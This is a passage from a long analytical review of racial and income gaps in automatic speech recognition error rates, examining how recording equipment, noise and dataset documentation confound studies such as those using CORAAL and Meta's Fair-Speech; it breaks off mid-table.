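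When two people say the same words and one gets a worse transcript, the cause must be in the sound, not the vocabulary or grammar. Koenecke and colleagues point to pronunciation, rhythm and pitch, and they think the systems had too little training audio from Black speakers. But the sound also depends on the recording channel. Hiss that covered the faint consonants in one group's recordings would also raise that group's WER on identical phrases.

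Koenecke and colleagues knew that the equipment varied, but they used only interviews with generally good audio and no significant background noise, and judged the differences unlikely to affect their main results. The article does not compare sound quality between the sites. Human transcribers marked some speech as unintelligible in 16% of the CORAAL passages and 11% of the Californian ones. The difference could reflect poorer recordings, unfamiliar speech or different transcription habits. Leaving out passages with questionable content barely changed the results.

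### Which interviews were on tape

CORAAL combines recordings from several research projects, which worked in different decades and each used their own equipment. Kendall and Farrington note in *Managing Sociolinguistic Data with the Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL)* that linguists made some of the recordings for other purposes, including those from Washington in 1968.

CORAAL has two sets of interviews from Washington, one recorded on reel-to-reel tape in 1968 and 1969 and one on digital recorders around 2016. Koenecke and colleagues used the digital set. They date the interviews to 2016, and their total of 108 CORAAL interviews matches the combined file counts in the *CORAAL User Guide* (Kendall and Farrington, 2018) for the digital Washington set (63), the Princeville set (32) and the Rochester set (13).

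Only the Princeville interviews were on tape. Princeville is a small town in North Carolina. According to ORAAL, the University of Oregon project that publishes the corpus, it is the oldest U.S. town incorporated by African Americans. Linguists interviewed residents there in 2003 and 2004, in homes, the fire house and other places, using cassette recorders and probably a good lapel microphone. Students later copied the tapes to compact discs and from there to a computer. Cassettes can record most of the frequencies that matter for speech, so hiss and background sound are more likely than missing frequencies to have caused errors.

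Koenecke and colleagues also asked a linguist to count AAE features in 50 passages from each CORAAL site. These included features of grammar, such as a missing "is", and of pronunciation, such as a dropped final consonant.

| Site | Recording | Median WER | AAE features per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Princeville | Cassette | 38% | 19 |
| Washington | Digital | 31% | 8.8 |
| Rochester, New York | Digital | 20% | 4.7 |
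| Sacramento, California | Digital | 18% | Not counted |
| Humboldt County, California | Digital | 15% | Not counted |

WER rose with the number of AAE features, which is good evidence that the way people speak affects recognition error. Princeville had both the most AAE features and the only tapes, so either could explain its high WER.

Koenecke and colleagues count 21 speakers from Princeville, but the corpus has only 16 main interviewees there, so some passages probably come from other people who were present. If the lapel microphone was on the main interviewee, it would have picked up the others from farther away, which may be another disadvantage.

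By a rough calculation, the tapes explain at most about a third of the gap between Black and white speakers. Weighting every speaker equally and using site medians in place of averages gives a WER of about 31% for Black speakers and 16% for white speakers, a gap of 15 points. If Princeville's WER would have been as low as Rochester's without the tapes, which is a generous assumption, the gap would fall to about 10 points, most of which comes from Washington. The digital recordings may also have differed in noise and distance, which this calculation ignores.

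### The same town on cassette and on film

Li and colleagues ran Whisper large-v2 on the 2021 release of CORAAL, which has seven sets of interviews. Two sets, Princeville and the 1968 Washington interviews, were recorded on tape. A third, from the Lower East Side of Manhattan, was recorded digitally, but the interviewees had no microphone of their own.

The researchers cut the interviews into single utterances by the interviewees, leaving out any with overlapping or unintelligible speech. Whisper's WER on these was 56% for Princeville, North Carolina, and between 25% and 27% for the two Georgia sets, Atlanta and Valdosta. Li and colleagues did not expect such a difference, because they regard the two states as close in geography and history.

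They then tested Whisper on 316 utterances by African American residents in *This Side of the River*, a documentary about Princeville recorded with professional equipment. Residents talk about much the same subjects in the film as in the interviews. Whisper's WER was 29.31%, close to the figures for Georgia.

Li and colleagues call the problem "confounding by provenance", where provenance means the place the data came from. In CORAAL, dialect and recording quality both vary by place. Recording quality is a confounder because it also affects WER and comes from the researchers' equipment, not from the speakers' circumstances.

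The idea is sound, but the film cannot show how large the effect is. The researchers treat recording quality as the only major difference between the film and the interviews, but several others could lower the WER:

- The people in the film may not be the people in the interviews, and they may speak more carefully in front of a camera.
- Film editors choose clear, coherent passages and often cut hesitations. If someone says "on the on the rise" and Whisper writes "on the rise", the WER is 40%, although the meaning is intact.
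- Whisper's training audio came from the internet, where the film is freely available, so the model may have trained on it.

The 27-point difference between cassette and film therefore combines the effects of equipment, speakers, style and editing, and perhaps of training data. A cleaner test would be to copy the film's soundtrack onto a cassette, digitize it again and transcribe both versions. Any difference in WER would then come from the tape, just as the differences in the replay experiments came from the microphones.

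### Other explanations for Princeville's error rate

Li and colleagues also ran Whisper on the full interviews, including the interviewers' speech. The table shows the results beside a measure of how unusual each set's wording is. To obtain this measure, the researchers trained a small language model on the transcripts of one set and had it predict the transcripts of every other set, character by character. Perplexity is roughly the number of characters the model has to choose among at each step, so a higher value means less familiar wording. The table gives the average for each set over the six models trained on the other sets. (The paper's list of WERs attaches three of them to the wrong places, and the table follows its discussion instead.)

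| Set | Recording | WER on full interviews | Average perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rochester | Digital | 13.67% | 7.5 |
| Valdosta | Digital | 19.09% | 9.1 |
| Washington, 2016 | Digital | 19.78% | 8.2 |
| Atlanta | Digital | 21.05% | 8.5 |
| Washington, 1968 | Reel-to-reel tape | 22.12% | 8.1 |
| Lower East Side | Digital, no interviewee microphone | 26.55% | 7.0 |
| Princeville | Cassette | 33.16% | 10.7 |

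Tape alone seems to have little effect on error here. WER on the 1968 Washington interviews is only one point higher than on the digital ones from Atlanta and about two points higher than on the digital ones from Washington. Even this small difference may have other causes, since 38 of the 68 speakers in the older set were under 19 and the tapes were made nearly half a century before the digital recordings. However, Li and colleagues report that on single utterances Whisper did considerably worse on the 1968 Washington set, the Lower East Side and Princeville than on the others. WER on full interviews may understate the difficulty because it includes the interviewers' speech, which may be easier to recognize.

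Princeville has both the highest perplexity and the highest WER, so its unusual wording is another possible cause. However, Valdosta has the second most unusual wording and one of the lowest WERs, which is evidence against this explanation. The Lower East Side provides better evidence than Princeville for an effect of recording, because its wording is the easiest to predict, yet its WER is the second highest. The missing microphone is a plausible reason. Error rates were also higher for recordings from microphones farther from the speaker in the Thai and Microsoft meetings.

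Perplexity cannot settle the question because it measures only wording. CORAAL's transcribers use standard spelling for most pronunciations, so a strong local accent would barely show in the text. The corpus also has only seven sets, and the Lower East Side set has just ten main speakers. ORAAL reports that median income in this neighbourhood was almost half that of Manhattan as a whole. If a comparison of rich and poor neighbourhoods included these interviews, the effect of the missing microphone would look like an effect of income.

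### Training on the corpus made Whisper worse on the film

Li and colleagues trained Whisper further on part of CORAAL to see whether more AAE would reduce its errors. Average WER on unseen utterances from the corpus fell from 34.35% to 27.15%. But on the film it rose from 29.31% to 82.07%, the opposite of what the researchers expected.

They conclude that models trained further on one collection may not work well outside it. A mismatch in equipment alone is unlikely to explain the failure, since about two-thirds of the training utterances came from digital recordings. The researchers left the part of Whisper that processes sound unchanged and trained only the part that writes the text. That part may have adapted to CORAAL's transcription style or to how its utterances begin and end, but the paper does not examine the errors. With a WER this high on only 316 utterances, a few long stretches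 of repeated or invented text could also account for much of the increase.

Whatever the cause, a lower WER on CORAAL after this training is not evidence of better recognition of AAE in general. The same applies to any system trained and tested on AAE speech from a single collection made with one set of equipment and one style of transcription.

### Comparing speakers who share the same equipment

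CORAAL's metadata could support better comparisons. It has columns for the recorder, the microphone and the method of digitization, so researchers can restrict a comparison to speakers with the same equipment. For example, CORAAL's *DTA metadata 2023.06* (2023) lists the portable tape recorder and lapel microphone used to interview a 14-year-old girl from Detroit in 1966, and the machine that later played the tape.

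Researchers could also use the corpus to test whether word error rate (WER) differs by social class. Kendall and Farrington explain that the 1968 Washington set includes a score for each speaker based on occupation, type of house and neighbourhood. The 2016 Washington set has rougher class groups estimated by the interviewers, and the Detroit set also has class groups. Comparing classes within one set would hold the recording medium roughly constant, but not the room, because interviewers in 1968 recorded some people at home and others in a church or an office. Neither Koenecke and colleagues nor Li and colleagues report WER by class.

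### Newer evidence on the gap

In *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested the 2022 versions of four commercial systems on about four hours of speech from a Washington State corpus. The 16 speakers, four from each ethnic group, read single words inside the sentence "write ___ today". Because the white and African American speakers come from the same region, comparing them avoids the difference between California and the eastern United States.

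| System | White | African American | Yakama | Chicano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7% | 9% | 12% | 13% |
| Apple | 14% | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| Google | 16% | 26% | 23% | 21% |
| IBM | 21% | 21% | 23% | 35% |
| Average | 15% | 20% | 21% | 23% |

(The Yakama are a Native American people in Washington State.)

The gap between African American and white speakers averaged five points, compared with 16 in the earlier study, and IBM's system showed no gap. People read word lists more carefully than they talk, and every word was read in the same sentence, so the test may understate the gap in conversation. Scott and colleagues state that recording conditions were constant and the quality consistently high. This makes equipment an unlikely cause of the gap, but they do not describe the microphones or rooms.

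The paper attributes the gap mainly to vowels, such as the difference between "cot" and "caught" that some speakers keep and others have lost. Its counts give this explanation little support. On Apple's system, African American speakers' errors coincided with the three tabulated features only 13 times out of 1,854 errors. The groups are also very small, and their reported sizes are inconsistent. One table lists four African American and four Yakama speakers, and another lists three and five.

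Larger and newer systems have not reliably closed such gaps. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. In each set, they compared standard American or southern British English with the accent that had the highest average WER. The average gap ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points. It narrowed significantly over time in only two of the eight sets, and in one of those it widened again with each of the latest releases.

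Most of the recordings are of people who learned English as a second language or who have British and Irish regional accents, so they do not measure the gap for AAE. Using the worst-recognized accent in each set also gives a larger gap than averaging over accents would. The researchers listened to samples and dropped collections with too many noisy, unintelligible recordings, so severe noise is an unlikely explanation for the gap, but smaller differences in recording quality between accents could remain.

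### Pronunciation and grammar within the corpus

The most detailed recent work on CORAAL compares utterances instead of groups of people. Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, studied 10,036 utterances by 223 speakers from eight sets of interviews to find out how much two features of AAE raise WER. One is leaving out "is" or "are", as in "she happy". The other, which also occurs in other varieties of English, is dropping the last consonant of a cluster, as in "tes" for "test".

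Their statistical models give each speaker a separate baseline WER. Since a speaker's utterances usually come from a single interview, the baseline captures most of the effect of the recorder and the room. This method separates the effects of speech from those of recording better than comparing Princeville with Georgia does. It works less well for speakers who contribute few utterances, or who always or never use the feature in question.

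A missing "is" or "are" was associated with a WER 9.7 to 13.6 points higher in all five systems tested. One added word could produce an effect this large. CORAAL's transcripts leave out the verb when the speaker does, so if a system writes "is" anyway in an eight-word utterance, WER rises by 12.5 points. Mojarad and Tang did not check what the systems wrote where the verb was missing. Whichever errors caused it, the result is good evidence that grammar affects WER, an effect Koenecke and colleagues could not have seen by comparing identical phrases.

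Dropped consonants made much less difference. They made systems less likely to transcribe the affected word correctly, but raised the WER of the utterance by at most 3.2 points, and for most systems this increase disappeared when each utterance counted only once. The larger of two versions of the same model had a lower overall WER, but the effect of either feature was not consistently smaller. The best of the five systems, the smallest English version of Whisper, had a WER of 28.5%, so these results are weak evidence of how large the effects are in the strongest current models.

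The result for dropped consonants also depends on the recordings. Mojarad and Tang used software to decide from the audio whether the speaker had pronounced the final consonant. On a sample of words, the software's labels matched one human listener's 64% of the time and another's 41% of the time, and the two listeners agreed with each other only 60% of the time. A final "t" that the tape failed to capture would sound much like one that the speaker dropped, so the software may have labeled some words in the sets from Princeville, Detroit and 1968 Washington as AAE pronunciations because of the recording. Random errors of this kind would make the measured effect of dropped consonants smaller than the real one.

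## Income labels in Meta's Fair-Speech dataset

In Meta's Fair-Speech dataset, speakers state their own income band, whereas Amazon's researchers had to infer people's circumstances from ZIP codes and the main studies of CORAAL did not compare speakers by social class. Researchers can therefore calculate word error rate (WER) directly for each Fair-Speech income band, but it is harder to tell whether a difference between bands comes from income or from something else about the speakers.

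### What the dataset contains

Meta paid 593 people in the United States to record voice assistant commands on mobile devices. Speakers responded in their own words to prompts, such as how they would search for a song or make plans with friends (Veliche, Huang and colleagues, 2024, *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition*). The 26,471 recordings averaged about seven seconds.

The Fair-Speech paper lists income under "geographic variation", although the bands depend only on income. The low band covers incomes up to $50,000 a year (335 speakers), the medium band $50,000 to $100,000 (217) and the affluent band more than $100,000 (41). The paper's text gives 50 affluent speakers, but the bands add up to the dataset's 593 speakers only with 41. Meta's page for the dataset describes the label as household income. The thresholds ignore household size and local prices, so a large family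 in an expensive city and a single person in a cheap town can fall into the same band.

### Error rates by income band

Veliche and colleagues tested two versions of Whisper and two Meta models trained on audio from social media videos. The smaller Meta model was trained on about 30,000 hours of speech transcribed by people, and the larger one on over 2 million hours, most of it transcribed by software.

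| Income band | Speakers | Small Meta model | Large Meta model | Whisper small | Whisper large-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 335 | 8.67% | 4.95% | 7.69% | 5.40% |
| Medium | 217 | 10.13% | 4.54% | 10.94% | 6.38% |
| Affluent | 41 | 6.99% | 3.07% | 5.55% | 3.62% |

All four models had their lowest WER on the affluent band, but WER did not fall steadily as income rose. Three of them had their highest WER on the medium band.

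Newer models show the same pattern. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on the dataset. All nine had their lowest WER on the affluent band, and eight had their highest on the medium band. The most accurate model, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, had a WER of 4.2% for low incomes, 5.7% for medium and 3.4% for affluent. But the nine results aren't independent, because all the models transcribed the same recordings. If the medium band happens to include a few speakers who are hard for every system to transcribe, every system will do worst on that band.

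Noise and cheap phones are unlikely to explain why the middle band did worst, since both should be most common in the low band. Differences in the mix of speakers between bands are a more plausible reason. With Whisper large-v2, WER was 9.52% for Black speakers and 3.96% for white speakers, and 7.91% for men and 3.86% for women. If a system had a WER of 9.5% for Black speakers and 4% for everyone else, regardless of income, its WER would be 5.1% in a band where 20% of speakers are Black and 6.5% in a band where 45% are.

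The affluent band's WER with Whisper large-v2 is 3.62%, lower than that of any ethnic group in the dataset (the lowest is 3.70%, for Asian speakers), so the band's ethnic mix cannot easily explain its result. But the band has only 41 people, so chance or a larger share of women could account for it.

Wording could also differ between bands, since Meta's page calls the commands "unscripted". People in one band may have dictated longer messages or mentioned rarer names and songs than people in another, and errors on those words would count towards that band's WER. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* instead treats Fair-Speech as identical sentences that everyone read aloud, so that only the sound can explain gaps between groups.

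### A regression that allows for individual speakers

A few unusual speakers can distort a group's average, so Veliche and colleagues also compared the groups with a statistical model, a mixed-effects Poisson regression. Liu, Veliche and Peng (2021), in *Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR*, had proposed it for this purpose. The model predicts how many word errors a system will make in each recording:

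Cᵢⱼ ~ Poisson(λᵢⱼ)

log(λᵢⱼ) = log(Nᵢⱼ) + μ + rᵢ + θ·xᵢⱼ

- Cᵢⱼ is the number of errors in recording j by speaker i, and λᵢⱼ is the number the model expects. The Poisson distribution describes counts with no upper limit, which suits word errors because a system can insert any number of extra words.
- Nᵢⱼ is the number of words spoken. Including its logarithm makes the expected errors proportional to the length of the recording.
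- μ is the effect of the speaker's group, such as an income band. This is called a fixed effect, and it is what the researchers want to measure.
- rᵢ is the effect of the individual speaker, called a random effect. The model assumes that these effects vary around zero with a standard deviation σ, which it estimates from the data.
- xᵢⱼ stands for any other measured factors, such as age or noise, and θ for the size of their effects.

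The model adds effects on a log scale, so they multiply the expected number of errors. If a group's μ corresponds to a WER of 5%, the model predicts 0.5 errors in a ten-word command from a typical speaker, and about 1.5 times as many, or 0.75, from a speaker whose rᵢ is 0.4. The ratio between two groups' WERs is the exponential of the difference between their values of μ.

Liu and colleagues showed the benefit of the regression in simulations. In one, two groups of 100 speakers had the same true WER, with considerable variation between speakers. The usual comparison, which treats every recording as independent, produced a statistically significant difference in 42.6% of simulations. The regression did so in 5.2%, close to the 5% expected by chance. In another simulation, a disturbance that raised errors by about 11% affected 70% of one group's recordings and 30% of the other's. The usual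 comparison produced a false difference 29.8% of the time, compared with 5.4% for a regression that included the disturbance.

A regression can adjust only for measured factors. Veliche and colleagues' equation allows for other factors, but their description mentions only the group and the speaker. The speaker effect absorbs differences between individual voices, phones and rooms. But if people in one income band generally had worse phones, the average harm to recognition would appear in μ as an effect of income.

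### Three ratios that do not fit together

The researchers fitted the regression to the results of the larger Meta model, not to Whisper's. For each pair of bands, they report a ratio of WERs with a 95% confidence interval and count a difference as significant if the interval excludes 1. The pair "Female, Male" has a ratio of 1.39, and men had the higher WER, so each ratio appears to be the second group's WER divided by the first's.

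| Pair as listed | Ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Low, Medium | 1.20 | 1.08 to 1.33 |
| Medium, Affluent | 0.72 | 0.62 to 0.83 |
| Low, Affluent | 1.14 | 0.88 to 1.48 |

If the medium band's WER is 1.2 times the low band's, and the affluent band's is 0.72 times the medium band's, the affluent band's should be 1.2 × 0.72 = 0.86 times the low band's. The paper gives 1.14, which would mean affluent speakers had a higher error rate than low-income ones.

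The paper most likely reports the last ratio the wrong way round, since 1 divided by 1.14 is 0.88, close to the expected 0.86. Fitting each pair separately could explain small mismatches, but not a gap as large as the one between 0.86 and 1.14. The age ratios are consistent, since 1.18 × 1.21 ≈ 1.43, the reported figure. If the last ratio is reversed, affluent speakers had about 12% fewer errors than low-income speakers. The interval includes 1 in either direction, so the difference is not statistically significant.

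The same Meta model's raw and regression results also conflict. Its raw WER was higher for the low band (4.95%) than for the medium band (4.54%), but the regression estimate is 20% higher for the medium band. This can happen if a few low-income speakers had very many errors, because those errors count in full towards the raw WER, while the regression assigns much of them to the individual speakers. The regression would then describe the error rate of the band's typical speaker rather than its total errors.

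### Comparing people who are alike in other ways

Herron, Richard and colleagues reanalysed the dataset in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (May 2026), using Whisper medium and two versions of wav2vec 2.0. Before any adjustment, they found significant differences in error by income, gender, age, ethnicity and first language. They doubted some of these differences. For example, the models made more errors on people aged 31 to 45 than on any other age group, although voices change little in middle age.

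Herron and colleagues averaged WER within each speaker, then across the speakers in each group. Suppose one person in a group makes 100 recordings with a WER of 30%, and nine others make ten each with a WER of 5%. If all recordings are equally long, the group's WER is about 18% when every recording counts equally and 7.5% when every person does. They also removed speakers and recordings with extreme error rates, and every recording with a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) below 10 dB.

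The researchers then compared only groups that differed in a single attribute. To test income, for instance, they would compare low-income and medium-income women of the same age band, ethnicity and first language. The differences by age, gender and income disappeared, but Black speakers still had higher error rates than average and white speakers lower ones. Among native English speakers, Black speakers had the highest error rates of any ethnic group with all three models.

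The result for Black speakers is convincing because it persists across models and methods. It also agrees with the racial gap Koenecke and colleagues found in commercial systems. The result for income is weaker. Herron and colleagues conclude they can reasonably rule out a broad effect of socioeconomic background, but a difference can also disappear because the groups have become too small for it to be detected.

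The groups were very small, averaging about four people. Herron, Rossato and colleagues (2026), in *Speaker Group Encoding in Self-supervised Speech Recognition Models*, found only 146 combinations of attributes among the 593 speakers. Pooling many such comparisons recovers some statistical power, but there were only 41 affluent speakers to spread across them.

It is also unclear how the reanalysis calculated an average for each speaker. *Speaker Group Encoding* reports that the public release has no speaker labels, so it used combinations of attributes instead. If the reanalysis did the same, most of its groups would contain a single "speaker" made up of several people. Herron, Rossato and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and typifying demographic unfairness in phoneme-level embeddings*, chose a different dataset partly because of the missing labels.

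Herron and colleagues also cite Fair-Speech as an example of a dataset recorded entirely "in the same conditions". This is hard to accept, because participants recorded themselves on mobile devices and Meta's description mentions no common phone, room or distance. The reanalysis shows that SNR varied between recordings, and it excluded the noisiest ones, which would have been unnecessary if conditions were uniform. The passage that calls the conditions the same also describes Fair-Speech's low-income group as more likely to face noise or old equipment.

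Discarding the noisy recordings may also have hidden part of any effect of income on recognition error, because low-income speakers may have recorded in noisier homes.

### How many speakers a test of income needs

Herron and colleagues give a formula for the number of speakers that each group needs:

n > 2 × (z_α + z_β)² × σ² / δ²

Here δ is the gap in WER that the test should detect and σ is the standard deviation of WER between speakers. The values z_α and z_β depend on how often the test may raise a false alarm and how often it may miss a real gap. For a 5% false alarm rate and an 80% chance of finding a real gap, they are usually 1.96 and 0.84. With the researchers' estimates of 10 points for δ and 15 points for σ, the formula gives

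2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.15² / 0.10² ≈ 35 speakers per group.

(They describe the test as one-sided, for which z_α would be 1.645 and the answer about 28, but their figure of 35 matches the two-sided value.)

The gap appears squared in the formula, so a gap five times smaller needs 25 times as many speakers.

| Gap to detect | Speakers per group if σ is 15 points | Speakers per group if σ is 5 points |
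|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 35 | 4 |
| 5 points | 141 | 16 |
| 2 points | about 880 | 98 |

With Whisper large-v2, the raw gap between the low and affluent bands is 1.8 points. If the spread is 15 points, testing for a gap of that size would require more people in each group than the whole dataset contains. Replacing 2/n in the formula with 1/335 + 1/41 gives the smallest gap that a comparison of these two bands could reliably detect, which is about 7 points. For the low and medium bands, it is about 3.7 points.

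The spread is probably smaller for the best current models, which make fewer errors overall. If it were five points, the smallest detectable gaps would be about 2.3 and 1.2 points. Recording more commands from the same people would help little, because it would make each person's average more precise without reducing the variation between people.

### Other tests by socioeconomic status

Tests on other datasets give mixed results. In *ASR4REAL*, Riviere, Copet and Synnaeve (2021) report that the recent models Facebook AI tested had important gaps by accent and even larger ones by socioeconomic status. This gave Meta's researchers a reason to collect income labels before they released Fair-Speech.

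*Classist Tools* (2024) ran three ASR models on the soundtracks of films and television shows and compared the output with online subtitles. WER was lower where the characters had higher status or were white. The speech could not be matched to individual characters, so the paper calculated one WER for each film or episode. A drama about a poor neighbourhood may have more street noise, shouting or music than one about lawyers, and subtitles often shorten what people say. The differences in WER could therefore come from the production as much as from the accents.

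*Voice of India* (2026), a benchmark of real-world speech, found the reverse pattern in India, where people with higher incomes had slightly higher WER. The researchers suggest that these speakers may mix languages more. Audio quality mattered far more than income. Between the quarter of recordings with the best estimated quality and the quarter with the worst, WER rose from 15.31% to 25.20% for ElevenLabs' Scribe and from 13.42% to 23.44% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Since poorer speakers did not have higher WER, either they probably did not make most of the bad recordings, or something else, such as mixing languages less, offset the effect of poor audio.

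### Adjusting for background noise

In *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models* (September 2026), Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues tested whether noise could explain the gaps in Fair-Speech, but only those between ethnic groups. They estimated each recording's SNR from its audio, fitted a straight line predicting WER from SNR, subtracted the predicted WER and tested whether the remaining error still differed by ethnicity.

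It did in all 34 combinations of Whisper model and numerical precision that they tried. The ratio of the worst-served group's WER to the best-served group's also grew after the adjustment in every case, by 4.7% to 32.3% and by 15.0% on average. For Whisper large-v3, the average increase would raise the ratio from 2.99 to about 3.4. Noise that an SNR estimate can detect is therefore unlikely to have caused the ethnic gap.

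The 34 results are not fully independent, because they come from the same recordings and closely related models. The test also treats recordings by one person as independent, which produced many false differences in Liu and colleagues' simulations. That assumption probably matters little here, because Veliche and colleagues also found significantly higher WER for Black speakers than for every other group when they used a regression that accounts for repeated recordings by the same speaker.

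The ratio may have widened without the gap growing in percentage points. Suppose two groups have WERs of 10% and 3.3%, and adjusting for noise removes one point from each. The gap stays at 6.7 points, but the ratio rises from 3.0 to 3.9. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* found that adding noise as loud as the speech to Fair-Speech had the opposite effect, shrinking the ratio between the worst-served and best-served ethnic groups for most of the nine models.

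In the same experiment, noise as loud as the speech raised Qwen3-ASR-1.7B's overall WER by 2.7 points, from 4.7% to 7.4%. Noise alone could therefore explain the model's 0.8-point gap between the low and affluent bands only if the share of recordings that noisy were roughly 30 percentage points higher in the low band. That seems unlikely, because Herron and colleagues found that most recordings in the dataset had an SNR above 10 dB. If the noise were quieter, the difference in share would have to be even larger.

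Ginjala and colleagues acknowledge that SNR does not measure reverberation or distortion, such as clipping, and that they did not test perceived audio quality. SNR also poorly reflects competing speech and the damage done by noise suppression, and its relationship with WER is only roughly linear.

Their main experiment points to another way devices could affect error. Developers often shrink ASR models to run on phones and other small devices. When the researchers set half of Whisper large-v3's internal weights to zero, WER rose by 7.89 points for Black speakers but only 0.43 points for Asian speakers. If cheaper phones have to run smaller models, their owners could get worse transcripts even from a perfect recording. This applies only when the device itself runs the model, and many services send the audio to a server instead.

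### What the labels leave out

Meta's page lists labels for gender, age, ethnicity, socioeconomic background, education and first language. It lists none for the phone's model or age, the room, the distance to the microphone or who else was present. A reanalysis of the dataset lists five attributes, without education, so users may not have education as a second measure of socioeconomic status. Transcribers skipped unintelligible audio, so the worst recordings may be missing.

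Later evaluations that use Fair-Speech have the same gaps. *ASR-FAIRBENCH* (Rai, Rahangdale and colleagues, 2025) presents a public leaderboard that applies a mixed-effects Poisson regression to Fair-Speech and combines the resulting fairness score with WER. A model's rank can therefore depend on differences between groups that may partly reflect how and where people recorded themselves.

If each recording's metadata included the phone model, researchers could compare error rates across income bands among people with the same phone, and across phones among people with similar incomes. Meta could perhaps still recover the phone models if the app or the vendor that collected the recordings kept them.

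## Proposals to document recording conditions in speech datasets

Researchers can compare CORAAL speakers who were recorded with the same equipment, but they cannot do this for Fair-Speech, which has no labels for phones or rooms. A dataset's documentation limits which explanations researchers can test later, and several groups have proposed standard forms for it.

### The augmented datasheet

A datasheet is a standard set of questions that a dataset's makers answer about its purpose, contents, collection and limits. Timnit Gebru and other researchers borrowed the idea from the electronics industry and proposed it for data of any kind. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues added 28 questions about speech. One of those colleagues, Allison Koenecke, also led the study of racial gaps in commercial speech recognition.

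They drew the questions from a review of datasets and papers. They searched three public repositories for speech datasets, found 432, and kept 220 after removing duplicates and wrongly categorized entries. They also searched for papers that mention speech together with bias, accents, dialects, diversity or fairness, and found 1,415. They judged 335 of these relevant and studied 178 in detail.

The step from 335 to 178 removed studies about making models more robust, because those studies deal with modelling techniques more than with data. That is a sensible limit for a form about datasets, but it probably also removed many studies of how noise and microphones affect errors. Most of the 28 questions concern the speakers, the content and the transcription. Three deal directly with recording conditions:

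- Did the makers collect all the data with the same method and setting, including the room, the microphone, the sampling rate and the number of channels?
- Is there background noise?
- Did the makers delete or adjust background noise to make the recordings similar in quality?

The researchers explain why each question matters. Volunteers who record themselves may differ in internet access and in how easily they can use a complicated app, as well as in their microphones and their distance from them. Someone building a synthetic voice usually wants quiet recordings, but training on recordings with noise from many surroundings can make a recognition model more robust.

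Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues link noise to socioeconomic status, citing Casey and colleagues' analysis of US noise maps, which found higher estimated noise levels where more residents have low status. This is limited evidence for speech data, because the outdoor differences were small and the maps do not cover indoor noise. A dataset without information on noise cannot show whether its poorer speakers recorded in noisier places.

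### How a quality cut changes a dataset

The researchers warn that anyone who removes background noise should do so in a principled way that keeps speakers of different socioeconomic levels in the data. For example, if two groups each contribute 1,000 recordings and the dataset's makers discard every recording with a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) below 10 dB, the group that recorded in noisier conditions would probably lose more of its data.

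| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings collected | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Recordings below 10 dB | 50 (5%) | 200 (20%) |
| Recordings kept | 950 | 800 |
| Share of dataset before the cut | 50% | 50% |
| Share of dataset after the cut | 54.3% | 45.7% |

Group B's share falls by only 4.3 percentage points, which is easy to overlook. Counting some of its recordings twice would restore its share but would not replace the 250 noisy recordings that were removed, 200 of which came from Group B. A model trained on the remaining data has no examples of speech in heavy noise, so it is likely to do worse in those conditions, where Group B more often needs it.

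If the makers use the dataset for testing instead, the cut can hide a gap in error rates between groups. Suppose a system has a word error rate (WER) of 6% on recordings above 10 dB and 25% on those below, for both groups, and all recordings are equally long. Group A's WER is 7.0% and Group B's is 9.8% before the cut, but both are 6% afterwards.

The cut may remove speakers as well as recordings. If each group has 100 speakers who make ten recordings each, and the noise comes from their homes, the cut could remove five speakers from Group A and 20 from Group B. If noisy homes are more common among the poorest members of Group B, the 80 who remain will be better off on average than the original 100.

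Such cuts are common. Herron and colleagues applied the same 10 dB cut to Fair-Speech but did not report how many recordings each income band lost. Reviewers of the Amharic telephone benchmark rejected noisy recordings, and Amazon's researchers dropped recordings with the lowest confidence scores. Each cut had a practical reason, since people cannot transcribe speech they cannot hear. Dataset makers could keep the noisy recordings in a labelled subset, or at least publish how many recordings each group had before and after the cut.

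### Data statements and Sound Check

Linguists at the University of Washington have been developing a different form, the data statement, since 2017. McMillan-Major and Bender (2024) present the third version in *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements*. This version has 17 elements that dataset makers fill in mostly with prose. In the tenth, "Capture Quality", they describe the quality of the recording equipment and anything about the situation that could have affected the recording.

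| Topic | Augmented datasheet | Data statement |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment and room | Whether they were the same throughout | Quality of the equipment and any effects of the situation |
| Background noise | Whether there is any | No separate item |
| Cleaning and filtering | Whether the makers deleted or adjusted noise | Every processing step, the filters, and whether the dataset includes the raw data |
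| Socioeconomic status | No separate question | A suggested attribute, reported for the dataset as a whole |

The data statement covers filtering better, because the makers give the technical details of each filter and the reason for using it. The datasheet covers noise better, because it includes a direct question about it that the makers cannot easily forget. McMillan-Major and Bender also advise makers to draft the statement before they collect any data, and to say so when they do not know something. This advice suits recording conditions, which are hard to reconstruct years later.

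In both forms, the makers describe the dataset as a whole. A maker can truthfully answer "yes, some recordings contain background noise," but a researcher still cannot tell which recordings are noisy or who made them. In the invented example, the answer would be the same if the two groups had equal amounts of noise.

In *Sound Check*, Agnew, Barnett and colleagues (2025) extended the original datasheet to audio in general, including music and environmental sounds, and published the extra questions with a longer version of the paper. Their audit of the datasets that researchers use is more important here.

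### What dataset makers write down

Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues tried out their form on five popular speech datasets. For three of them (LibriSpeech, Common Voice and VoxPopuli, a collection of European Parliament speeches), they found no standard recording equipment and no exact description of the equipment used for each recording. They point out that often only a dataset's makers know the answers to the form's questions.

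Reid and Williams (2023), in *Right the docs*, checked the websites, papers and accompanying files of nine voice datasets for 41 pieces of information. They chose datasets that differed in purpose and origin. The table lists seven of the 41.

| Information | Datasets that state it | Datasets that only imply it |
|---|---|---|
| Total hours of speech | 9 | 0 |
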